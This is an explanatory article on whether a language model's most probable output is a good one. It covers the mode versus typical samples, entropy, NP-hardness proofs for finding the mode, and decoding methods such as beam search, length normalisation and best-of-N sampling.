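# Is a language model's most probable output a good output, and does it matter that finding it is NP-hard?

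## What is the mode of a language model, and how does it differ from a typical output?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, usually given some earlier text such as a question or a sentence to translate. Chatbots, translation systems and coding assistants all produce their answers from such models. The model supplies only probabilities, so each system also needs a rule for choosing one text. An obvious rule is to output the most probable text, which statisticians call the mode.

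The rule has two problems. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the mode. When researchers have found the mode, particularly for translation models, it has often been a bad text, and sometimes an empty one. If the mode is bad, the difficulty of finding it may not matter much, but that depends on when and why modes are bad.

### Texts as sequences of tokens

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. According to Aboulalaâ's *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens, up to about a hundred thousand. Most modern models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token,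 and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. The vocabulary also contains an end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text stops.

Nearly all large language models that write text are autoregressive: they give the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

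p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) × p(end | x, y₁, …, yₙ).

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, then a full stop 0.8, then the end-of-sequence token 0.95. The complete answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Without the last factor, the product would be the probability that an answer begins with "Paris" and a full stop.

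A text of 1,100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³³¹, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability, the logarithm of the text's probability, which equals the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. In base 2, the log-probability of that text is −1,100. Taking logarithms preserves the ranking of texts, so the most probable text also has the highest log-probability. No token's probability exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise the log-probability, and long texts tend to score lower.

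Several token sequences can spell the same text, so the most probable token sequence may not spell the most probable text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They found that the standard split usually has almost all of a string's probability, so for most strings the distinction makes no difference. The word "tongueless" is an exception. Under Google's Gemma model, its standard split has 47% of the word's probability, and the more natural "tongue" plus "less" has 52%. Work on text generation generally treats each token sequence as a separate output, even when two sequences spell the same text.

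### The mode, and why there always is one

The mode is the complete output, ending with the end-of-sequence token, that has the highest probability under the model for a given prompt. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding is the rule that outputs the mode. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, note that the name comes from classifiers that apply Bayes' rule to a prior, and that the field has kept it even though translation models do not do this.

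Every language model has at least one mode, because the probabilities of all finite texts sum to 1. This needs an argument because there are infinitely many possible texts, and an infinite set of numbers may have no largest member, as with 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Take any text whose probability is above zero, say 0.001. At most 1,000 texts can be at least that probable, since any more would push the total above 1. The most probable text must therefore be one of these finitely many texts. If two texts tie for most probable, either counts as a mode.

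The probabilities of a model's finite outputs do not always sum to 1. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, describe a coin that lands heads or tails with equal probability on the first toss. After a first head it lands heads forever, while after a first tail each further step is either another tail or a stop. Every next-step distribution is valid, yet finite sequences have only half of the total probability, and the endless sequence of heads has the other half. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, proved that this cannot happen in models with the Transformer architecture, the neural-network design behind most large language models.

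Knowing that a mode exists does little to help find it. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) studies recurrent networks, an older design. It proves that an algorithm can always find the most probable text when the probabilities sum to 1, but that the length of this text can exceed every computable bound.

### Sampling, temperature and greedy decoding

The simplest way to generate text from an autoregressive model is to sample. A program draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, draws the next token from the new distribution, and repeats until it draws the end-of-sequence token. Eikema and Aziz, like many statisticians, call this ancestral sampling. It produces each complete text with the probability the model assigns to it, so in the long run a text with probability 0.68 makes up 68% of samples.

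Most systems adjust the randomness of sampling with a setting called temperature. Before each draw, the program raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already more probable, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal. As T approaches zero, the most probable token's probability approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step.

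Greedy decoding does not always find the mode. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, classes it as an approximation to MAP decoding, because it picks the most probable token at each step rather than the most probable whole text. Suppose every text is two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten different tokens can follow A, each with probability 0.1. Two can follow B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.06, while the mode starts with B and has probability 0.36.

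Greedy decoding starts with A, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The mode starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, six times as much. Greedy decoding misses it because A's larger probability is split among ten continuations, which can't be seen from the first next-token distribution. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because it moves the output towards the greedy text, which here means away from the mode. At a temperature of 0.5, A's probability rises from 0.60 to about 0.69, and the mode comes up in about 30% of draws instead of 36%.

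A decoder that kept both A and B for one more step would have found the right answer. Beam search applies this idea by keeping several partial texts at each step.

### The most probable output and the typical output

In the two-token example, the mode is also a fairly ordinary output, since it appears in more than a third of samples. For longer texts, the mode can be very different from a typical output. The standard illustration is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If someone flips it 100 times, heads is more likely on every flip, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, even though a typical sequence has only about 60.

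| Heads in 100 flips | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 80 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% |
| 70 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0% |

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is about eleven million times more probable than any one sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with 60 heads that together they carry about 8% of the probability, and sequences with between 50 and 70 heads carry about 97%. A sample will therefore almost certainly be one of this large group of typical sequences, each of which is individually improbable, rather than the single most probable sequence.

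Entropy makes the distinction between the mode and a typical outcome exact. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of its samples, and it measures how widely the distribution spreads its probability over different outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin flip, and about 0.971 bits for one flip of the 60% coin, or 97.1 bits for 100 flips. A typical outcome is one whose surprisal is close to the entropy. A sequence with exactly 60 heads is typical because its surprisal is also 97.1 bits, while the sequence of all heads, which is the mode, has a surprisal of only 73.7 bits.

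In *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of an information theory textbook, MacKay (2003) demonstrates the effect by sampling strings of 100 symbols, each of which is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The entropy of such a string is 46.9 bits. Fifteen random strings had surprisals between 37.3 and 65.9 bits, while the most probable string, all zeros, has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits. MacKay also warns that the probabilities of typical strings can differ by large factors, even though their log-probabilities are similar. With the 60% coin, a sequence with 65 heads is nearly 58 times as probable as one with 55, though both are ordinary results.

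Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, apply the same reasoning to language models: samples come overwhelmingly from the typical set, even though some texts outside it are individually more probable than anything in it. Unlike sentences, the coin sequences all have the same length and consist of independent flips. But the reasoning depends on the output containing many small choices, each with a most likely option and several decent alternatives, and translators face such choices all the time.

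Eikema and Aziz measured how widely translation models spread their probability by drawing 1,000 translations of each sentence in a test set. When their model translated English news into German, all 1,000 samples were different for 46.7% of the sentences. This rose to 86.8% for Nepali into English, where the model had far less training data. For such sentences, the samples don't show which translation is the mode, and the mode may have only a tiny share of the probability.

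In some other tasks, the most probable output is also a typical one. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammatical error correction, where a flawed sentence has only a few sensible corrections. The model's most probable correction had 40% of the probability on average.

Entropy gives a rough guide to whether the mode and a typical sample will coincide. The mode has the lowest surprisal of any output, so its surprisal is at most the average, which is the entropy. If the entropy over complete outputs is 1 bit, the mode must have a probability of at least one half, but if the entropy is 97 bits, the guaranteed minimum is only 2⁻⁹⁷. The mode and a typical sample will therefore often coincide for a prompt with one short answer, but there is little reason to expect this for a request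 to write a story.

### What it means for finding the mode to be hard

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. For example, setting x and z to true and y to false makes "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" true, which is quick to check. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible settings, and no known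 algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another whose answer gives the answer to the first. If SAT reduces to some problem, a fast algorithm for that problem would also solve SAT quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved that they differ. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many settings satisfy a formula. For the formula above, two of the eight settings do. The count also tells us whether any setting satisfies the formula, so counting is at least as hard as deciding. A problem is #P-hard if every problem in #P reduces to it.

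Finding the mode resembles SAT in that an answer is easy to check but hard to find. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) frame it as a yes-or-no problem: given a model, a length and a threshold, is there a complete text of that length whose probability reaches the threshold? To check a proposed text, you multiply its next-token probabilities. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20, and Pachet and Roy prove by a reduction from SAT that the general problem is NP-hard. Sampling a text of that length from the model, by contrast, takes only 20 steps.

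### Whether the mode can be found, and whether it is worth finding

How good the mode is has little to do with how hard it is to find. With the biased coin, greedy decoding finds the mode easily because the flips are independent, but the result looks nothing like a typical sequence of flips. Pachet and Roy's proof, by contrast, uses a model whose most probable text gives a solution to a logical formula whenever the formula has one. That text would be very useful, but no known algorithm can reliably produce it in polynomial time.

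Whether a real model's mode is worth finding depends on what the probabilities measure and on what the user wants. Aboulalaâ remarks that high probability means "typical, not correct", with "typical" in the everyday sense of common, and that no term in the training objective refers to the world. Training fits the whole distribution to a body of text, with no special treatment of the most probable outputs. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that human-like text has a surprisal close to the entropy of natural language, and that text well above or below that level is undesirable. If they are right, the mode is a poor target for a story or an essay, even if a computer could find it easily. The argument is much weaker for a sum or a factual question, where there may be only one right answer and a good model should put most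 of its probability there.

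## Why is finding the most probable string NP-hard?

Pachet and Roy prove that the problem is NP-hard by turning any logical formula into a small language model whose most probable string shows whether the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding the most probable string would therefore also solve SAT quickly. Their model is artificial, but it is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows which features of an autoregressive model make the search hard.

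### A model whose mode solves a formula

Pachet and Roy's model is built from a formula with m variables, written as a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins a few variables or negated variables with "or". The model first writes one token per variable, 1 for true or 0 for false, each with probability 1/2. These m tokens form a complete setting of the variables, and each of the 2ᵐ possible settings has probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the setting makes the formula true, the model then ends the text with probability 1. Otherwise it adds one more random bit and then ends.

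The extra bit makes every satisfying text exactly twice as probable as every failing one. A setting that satisfies the formula leads to one complete text with probability 2⁻ᵐ, while a setting that fails leads to two complete texts with half that probability each.

The formula from the previous section, "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)", has three variables and so eight settings. Two of them satisfy it:

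| First three bits (x, y, z) | Clause that fails | Complete texts | Probability of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010, 101 | none | 2 | 1/8 |
| 000, 001 | x or y | 4 | 1/16 |
| 100, 110 | not x or z | 4 | 1/16 |
| 011, 111 | not y or not z | 4 | 1/16 |

The two satisfying texts tie for the mode, so a MAP decoder returns one of them, and that text's first three bits satisfy the formula. Adding the clauses "(x or not y)" and "(not x or y)" forces x and y to be equal, and then none of the eight settings satisfies the formula. The model now has 16 texts with probability 1/16 each. The decoder may return any of them, but the first three bits won't satisfy the formula.

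Anyone with a MAP decoder could therefore decide whether a formula has a solution by building the model, running the decoder and checking whether the first m bits of the output satisfy the formula. If they don't, no solution exists, because a text that began with one would have been more probable.

A reduction must also be fast, and this one is, because building the model doesn't require solving the formula. The model's description is the formula plus a short rule, and computing a next-token probability takes at most one pass through the formula. The only slow step is finding the most probable string, which the decoder does.

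The usual shortcuts don't help with this model. For the first m steps, both bits have probability 1/2 whatever came before, so the next-token probabilities contain no information about where the mode is. Greedy decoding therefore chooses each of these bits arbitrarily, and beam search chooses arbitrarily which partial texts to keep. Sampling is easy, but if a formula has 100 variables and only one solution, a sample finds it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

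Pachet and Roy also show that the yes-or-no version of the problem, with a stated length and threshold, is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP as well as NP-hard. It is therefore exactly as hard as SAT. For a formula with m variables, the length is m + 1, counting the end-of-sequence token, and the threshold is 2⁻ᵐ.

The stated length matters for membership in NP. Goodman (1998), in *Parsing Inside-Out*, a doctoral thesis on the statistical analysis of sentences, explains why for a related problem. If the length is left open, the most probable string might be exponentially long, and just reading it would take too long. Goodman therefore writes the length in unary, as n strokes, so that the input grows with the length of the string.

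Restricting the decoder to texts of one length doesn't make its job easier. Suppose that it must find the most probable text that ends at position m + 1. In Pachet and Roy's model, a satisfying text of that length has probability 2⁻ᵐ and a failing one has probability zero, so the decoder still has to solve the formula. The same argument covers a request for a line with a fixed number of syllables, since every token might be one syllable long. (Computing the total probability of all texts of a given length is #P-hard.)

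### Rough approximations are hard too

A user might accept a text half as probable as the mode, but a small change to the construction, which Pachet and Roy do not make, makes the gap much larger. After a failing setting, the model adds k random bits instead of one. Each failing setting then leads to 2ᵏ texts, each with probability 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ᵏ⁾, while the satisfying texts keep their probability of 2⁻ᵐ. With k = 10, the three-variable example has two texts at 1/8 and 6,144 texts at 1/8,192.

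The gap is now a factor of 2ᵏ, and k can be much larger than m without making the model's description much longer. For a formula with 100 variables and k = 1,000, a satisfying text is about 10³⁰¹ times as probable as a failing one. An algorithm that always returned a text within a factor of 10³⁰⁰ of the mode's probability would therefore have to return a satisfying text whenever the formula had a solution. This means that even such a weak guarantee is NP-hard to provide.

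Approximating the most probable text is still hard if we measure the error in log-probabilities. In base 2, a satisfying text has a log-probability of −m and a failing one has −(m + k). If k = m², the failing text's log-probability is m + 1 times the satisfying text's, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a log-probability within a constant factor of the best one.

Finding the most probable text is still hard when all texts have the same length, so the difficulty doesn't come from probability favouring short texts. The failing texts in this version are longer than the satisfying ones, but the model can be changed to write k zeros after a satisfying setting, each with probability 1, instead of stopping. Every text then has the same length, and the gap is still 2ᵏ. Dividing each log-probability by the text's length, as some decoders do, would therefore leave the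 ranking unchanged.

### Recurrent networks

Pachet and Roy's theorem covers every model whose next-token probabilities an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* shows that the hard cases in this very broad class include neural networks with a single layer, which updates a fixed-length list of numbers after each token. These networks compute next-token probabilities with softmax, the function most language models use, which exponentiates a score for each token and rescales the results to sum to 1.

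The reduction starts from another NP-complete problem, deciding whether n variables, each 0 or 1, can be set to satisfy all of k linear inequalities. The network stores n random bits as a setting of the variables, counts the number d of inequalities they satisfy, and ends the text at that point with probability (d + 1)/(k + 2). It is extremely unlikely to end the text anywhere else. The most probable text is therefore the setting that satisfies the most inequalities. The network ends the text with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2) after a setting that satisfies all of them, compared with k/(k + 2) after a setting that misses one.

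Finding the most probable text of polynomial length is therefore NP-complete for these networks. The reduction also shows that the problem is APX-hard, so no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the highest probability unless P equals NP. This does not rule out a method that stays within some fixed factor of the highest probability. The version with k extra bits does rule out such a method, but for Pachet and Roy's broader class of models.

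If texts can be any length, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm, however slow, can solve every case. A recurrent network whose numbers have unlimited precision can simulate any computer program, at one step per token. The proof uses a network that has a one-letter alphabet and is very unlikely to end a text until some time after the simulated program halts. If the program never halts, every finite text has a probability below 0.12. If it does halt, some text about three times as long as the program's run has a probability of at least 0.25. An algorithm that could determine whether some text has a probability above 0.12 could therefore determine whether the program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

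The undecidable cases depend on networks whose finite texts have probabilities that sum to less than 1. When the simulated program never halts, finite texts have about 14% of the probability, and the endless text has the rest. If the probabilities of finite texts sum to 1, a simple procedure can determine whether any text has a probability above c. It lists the texts one by one and adds up their probabilities. It stops with "yes" if a text's probability exceeds c, or with "no" once the total passes 1 − c, since the remaining probability is then too small for any unlisted text to exceed c. The procedure always stops, but no computable function bounds how long it takes.

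Transformers avoid this problem, as Cotterell and colleagues explain. Attention combines information from different tokens by taking weighted averages, so the network's internal vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The probability of ending the text therefore never falls below some positive number ε, which depends on the network's weights.

This also limits how long a transformer's mode can be. The empty text has a probability of at least ε. A text of n tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, because at each step the model gives a probability of at least ε to ending the text instead. Any text longer than (1/ε) × ln(1/ε) tokens is therefore less probable than the empty one. If ε is one in a million, the mode has at most about 14 million tokens. This limit is very loose, but a computer can calculate it.

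### Models with short memories

Finding the most probable text is easy for some models, such as Markov models, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current token. If two partial texts have the same length and end in the same token, any given continuation has the same probability after both, so the decoder can discard the less probable text. It therefore needs to keep only one partial text for each possible last token. At each step, it extends these texts with every possible next token and again keeps the most probable text for each last token.

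This method is a form of dynamic programming called the Viterbi algorithm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each step takes 50,000² = 2.5 billion multiplications, so a text of 20 tokens takes about 50 billion, which an ordinary computer can easily do. Checking all 10⁹⁴ sequences would be infeasible.

The method works only if a short summary of a partial text, such as its last token, determines what can follow. Pachet and Roy emphasise that general autoregressive models have no such summary. In their construction, whether the text stops depends on all m bits, so two partial texts that end in the same bit may have different continuations.

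The limited context of real models doesn't make the search much easier. A transformer that reads at most the last 1,000 tokens is a Markov model whose "current token" is a block of 1,000 tokens. But the decoder would have to keep a partial text for every possible block, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them.

Even a model with a short memory can be hard to decode if the memory is hidden. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a fixed set of states, writing tokens as it moves. Its next move depends only on its current state, but the reader sees only the tokens. The Viterbi algorithm still finds the most probable path through the states, but Goodman proved that finding the most probable string of a given length is NP-complete. The problems differ because many paths can produce the same string, and the string's probability is the sum of theirs. One partial string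 may be more probable ending in state A and another ending in state B, so the decoder can't discard either.

Goodman's proof starts from formulas in which each clause has three parts. Each string in his construction begins with one digit per clause, which indicates the part that is supposed to make the clause true, followed by a T or F for each variable. The model has a separate branch for each part of each clause and picks one at random. For instance, the branch for the second part of the first clause always writes 2 as the first digit and gives the variable in that part the value that makes the part true. It fills in everything else at random.

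If each digit picks out a part of its clause that the letters make true, one branch per clause can produce the string. Any other string can come from fewer branches, so it is less probable. Goodman's example is the formula "(not x₁ or not x₂ or x₄) and (x₁ or x₃ or not x₄) and (not x₄ or x₃ or x₁)". In the string 131FTFF, the digits pick out a true part of each of the three clauses, so three branches can produce it. Each contributes 1/648, for a total of 1/216. A string whose digits pick out a true part of only two clauses has a probability of 2/648, or 1/324.

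A hidden Markov model is also an autoregressive model in Pachet and Roy's sense, since a simple running calculation over the states gives its next-token probabilities. So Goodman's theorem already implies that finding the mode is NP-hard for autoregressive models in general. The difficulty in Goodman's model comes from having to add up the probabilities of many hidden paths for each text. Pachet and Roy's model, like the recurrent networks, has only one path per text, and finding the mode is hard because of the model's long memory.

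### Splitting a fixed text into tokens

Geh and colleagues prove that even when the text is fixed, finding the most probable way to split it into tokens is NP-complete. Their proof uses a string with "abc" once for each variable in a formula, followed by one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary allows "abc" to be split in two ways, as "a" plus "bc", which stands for true, or as "ab" plus "c", which stands for false. Splitting the whole string therefore assigns a value to each variable.

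The model gives each "d" a probability of 0.9 if the chosen setting satisfies the corresponding clause, and a much lower probability if it doesn't. For the three-variable formula above, the string is "abcabcabcddd" and has eight possible splits. The two that correspond to solutions have a probability of about 0.048 each, and the other six are much less probable. As with the full decoding problem, the difficulty depends on the model using tokens from far back in the sequence. If each token's probability depended only on the previous token, dynamic programming would find the best split.

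Geh and colleagues also searched for splits more probable than the standard one. They used a branch-and-bound algorithm, which abandons a partial split once it is less probable than the best complete split found so far. They tested three models on a sentence lengthened word by word, with a limit of one hour per search. The search time grew exponentially with sentence length, and the search always returned the standard split. The made-up word "Hypnopaturist" is a more extreme exception than "tongueless". Its standard split had only 0.04% of the probability, while another split had 99.48%.

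The simple rule that produces the standard split thus nearly always gives the right answer, even though no efficient algorithm can guarantee one. Similarly, a decoding heuristic might often find the mode without anyone being able to prove that it had.

### What the theorems leave open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the most probable string for every model in the class. For some models the string is still easy to find, and the theorems don't show how common the hard models are or whether any model in use is one of them.

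The problem is hard only if the mode is very improbable. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N samples, computes the probability of each and keeps the most probable one. If the mode has probability p, the chance that none of the samples is the mode is (1 − p)ᴺ. The grammar-correction model in the previous section gave its most probable correction a probability of 40% on average. At that probability, ten samples miss the mode only 0.6% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that best-of-N sampling provably maximises the likelihood if N is large enough.

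N must be roughly 1/p, so the method fails on Pachet and Roy's model, where p can be as small as 2⁻ᵐ. The theorem therefore matters more for long translations and stories than for short factual answers. But a tiny p alone doesn't make a mode hard to find, as in the biased coin example.

Pachet and Roy's model sometimes gives a token a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which a model that uses softmax can't do because it gives every token some probability. But satisfying texts remain the most probable if the forbidden tokens, which originally had a probability of 0, get a small enough probability instead. Suppose that at each step the model gives these tokens a total probability of δ = 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ and scales down the others to make room. Each satisfying text then keeps at least three quarters of its original probability of 2⁻ᵐ, while a failing text has at most half of 2⁻ᵐ and a text with a forbidden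 token has at most a quarter. In the three-variable example, δ is 1/32, and the probabilities are about 0.110 for a satisfying text, 0.053 for a failing one, and at most 0.031 for a text with a forbidden token.

The leak, δ, must shrink as the formula grows. If the model always had a 1% chance of ending the text immediately, the empty text would be more probable than any satisfying text once the formula had seven variables, since 2⁻⁷ is less than 0.01. With 100 variables, δ has to be about 2 × 10⁻³¹, which softmax produces when the scores of permitted and forbidden tokens differ by about 70. δ can stay constant if all the candidates have the same length, as in Geh and colleagues' proof, which uses only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

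### One fixed transformer and many prompts

The theorems also treat the model as part of the input. Each formula gets its own model, and the decoder must work for all of them. People who use language models instead give many prompts to one model with fixed weights. For the hardness result to apply to them, a single model would have to read the formula from its prompt and behave like the model in Pachet and Roy's proof.

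In theory, transformers can do the main part of this job. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, construct a transformer that reads the description of a logical circuit, followed by some input bits, and computes the circuit's output. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The transformer needs two layers for each level of depth. A formula made of clauses has a depth of three, with one level each for "not", "or" and "and", so six layers are enough however many variables and clauses the formula has.

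In the first of the two layers for each level, attention fetches the values of each gate's inputs, which earlier layers have computed. The second layer computes the fraction of each gate's inputs that are 1 and compares it with a threshold. For example, an "or" gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, while an "and" gate outputs 1 only if all of them are.

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that transformers of this kind can't solve SAT in a single pass, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. This is consistent with the hardness argument, which only requires the transformer to check a solution. The transformer would write random bits and then test them against the formula in its prompt, and the decoder would have to find bits that pass. If this works, finding the mode is NP-hard for one fixed transformer, with running time measured against the length of the prompt.

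Proving this for transformers that generate text takes more work. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, tokens in the circuit's description attend to the input bits that follow, but tokens in a text-generating transformer can't attend to later ones. One possible solution is for the model to write an extra token for each clause after the random bits, recording whether the clause holds. To choose that token, it would only need to attend back to the clause and the bits for its variables. The earlier text determines these extra tokens, so each would have a probability of almost 1, and the ranking of the texts would stay the same. This is a sketch rather than a proof, though the lookups it needs are similar to the ones that Merrill and Sabharwal construct.

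Their transformer is also idealised. They set its weights by hand, and nobody has shown that training would produce anything similar. Each token divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions and ignores all others, whereas in an ordinary transformer every position gets some attention. The precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the input, while a real transformer's precision is fixed.

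Because of the last two differences, finding the mode of a transformer with ordinary attention and fixed weights takes, strictly speaking, only polynomial time. The probability of ending the text immediately never falls below a positive constant ε, so the mode has a probability of at least ε for every prompt. Every partial text that leads to the mode must be at least as probable as the mode itself. At most 1/ε partial texts of any given length can have a probability of ε or more, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A decoder that discards all the others will still find the mode, and the number of partial texts it examines doesn't grow with the prompt.

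This result may not help much in practice, because ε may be tiny. If ε were 10⁻³⁰, the decoder might have to examine 10³⁰ partial texts of each length. The argument also fails if the user asks for a text of a particular length, because the mode could then be less probable than the empty text.

A real model also has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, a gigantic table could list the mode for each one, and lookup would be fast. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as inputs become longer without limit, not how much work a particular model and prompt require. Merrill and Sabharwal give the same warning about their own results, which hold only for sufficiently long inputs. The theorems are a good reason not to expect an efficient decoder that finds the mode for every model and every prompt, but only experiments can show how long the search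 takes on a trained translation model.

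## What do decoders do instead of exact search?

Most decoders either search a small part of the space of possible texts or sample from it at random. Translation systems have long used beam search, which looks for a highly probable text but may not find the most probable one. Chatbots and reasoning models usually sample. In both cases, developers learned from experience not to favor the most probable text too strongly.

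### Beam search, step by step

Beam search builds several partial texts in parallel. At each step, it extends each one with every token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of each result, keeps the k most probable and permanently discards the rest. The number k is called the beam width, and a beam width of 1 is greedy decoding.

Imagine a small model translating the German phrase "vielen Dank" into English. It gives "many" a probability of 0.45 as the first token, "thank" 0.35, and the end-of-sequence token 0.20. Ending at once would make the translation empty. With a beam width of 2, the search runs as follows:

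| Step | Most probable candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "many" 0.450; "thank" 0.350; empty text 0.200 | "many", "thank" |
| 2 | "thank you" 0.350 × 0.90 = 0.315; "many thanks" 0.450 × 0.40 = 0.180; "many regards" 0.450 × 0.35 = 0.158; "many" and end 0.450 × 0.25 = 0.113 | "thank you", "many thanks" |
| 3 | "thank you" and end 0.315 × 0.60 = 0.189; "many thanks" and end 0.180 × 0.90 = 0.162; "thank you very" 0.315 × 0.20 = 0.063 | both finished texts |

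The decoder returns "thank you", which has a probability of 0.189. Greedy decoding would have started with "many" and returned "many thanks", with a probability of 0.162. But the mode is the empty text, with a probability of 0.200. Beam search discarded it at the first step because two partial texts were more probable, although every completion of those two is less probable than the empty text. A beam width of 3 would have kept the empty text and returned it.

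Beam search takes little compute. With a beam width of 5, a 20-token translation requires computing about 100 next-token distributions. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, note that a wide enough beam always finds the most probable output, but a beam that discards nothing grows exponentially with the length of the text.

The decoder adds one token to each unfinished text in the beam at every step, so these texts all have the same length. This makes it fair to compare their probabilities, since longer texts tend to be less probable.

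Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* that programs treat finished texts in two ways. In the "vanilla" version, which much research assumes, finished texts stay in the beam and compete with longer, unfinished ones until all k places hold finished texts. Popular software libraries instead set finished texts aside, stop when they have k of them, and return the best. The vanilla version scored slightly higher in all eight translation directions that Kasai and colleagues tested. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, however, it scored 28.0 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 30.3 for the library version and 30.7 for greedy decoding.

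### Length normalisation

Even when a decoder compares all finished texts on the same basis, choosing the most probable one favours short texts. Decoders usually correct for this with length normalisation, which divides each text's log-probability by its number of tokens before choosing the highest result. This is equivalent to ranking texts by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. In the example, the empty text has a base-2 log-probability of −2.32 and only one token, which marks the end of the sequence. "Thank you" has −2.40 over three tokens, or −0.80 per token, so it now scores well above the empty text.

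Length normalisation can also favour long texts too much. Suppose that "thank you very" always continues with "much" and then ends. "Thank you very much" has a probability of 0.063, a third that of "thank you", but its normalised score is slightly higher, at −0.798 compared with −0.801.

Some decoders add a fixed reward for each token instead. In the example, a reward of 0.05 puts "thank you" ahead of the empty text but is too small to help "thank you very much". Developers have to tune the reward on sample translations because its size can't be worked out from the model's probabilities. Either correction changes the score that the decoder tries to maximise, so its output may differ from the mode even if the search is perfect. Zenn and Geiping report that vLLM, a program for running language models, builds length normalisation into its beam search, so users may not notice the change.

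### Best-of-N selection by likelihood

Best-of-N sampling doesn't use a beam. Finding a mode of probability p takes roughly 1/p samples on average, as estimated earlier, but a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/p. For the empty translation above, with p = 0.2, that is 14 samples. For a mode with a probability of one in a million, it is about three million. Zenn and Geiping used 8, 16 and 32 samples in their experiments, and even 32 samples give a 95% chance only if the mode has a probability of about 9% or more.

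A best-of-N decoder that misses the mode still returns an unusually probable text. If texts are ranked from most to least probable, the most probable of 32 samples has a 95% chance of falling within the top 9% or so of the probability mass. For 100 flips of the 60% coin, that sample would typically have about 70 heads, far fewer than the mode's 100.

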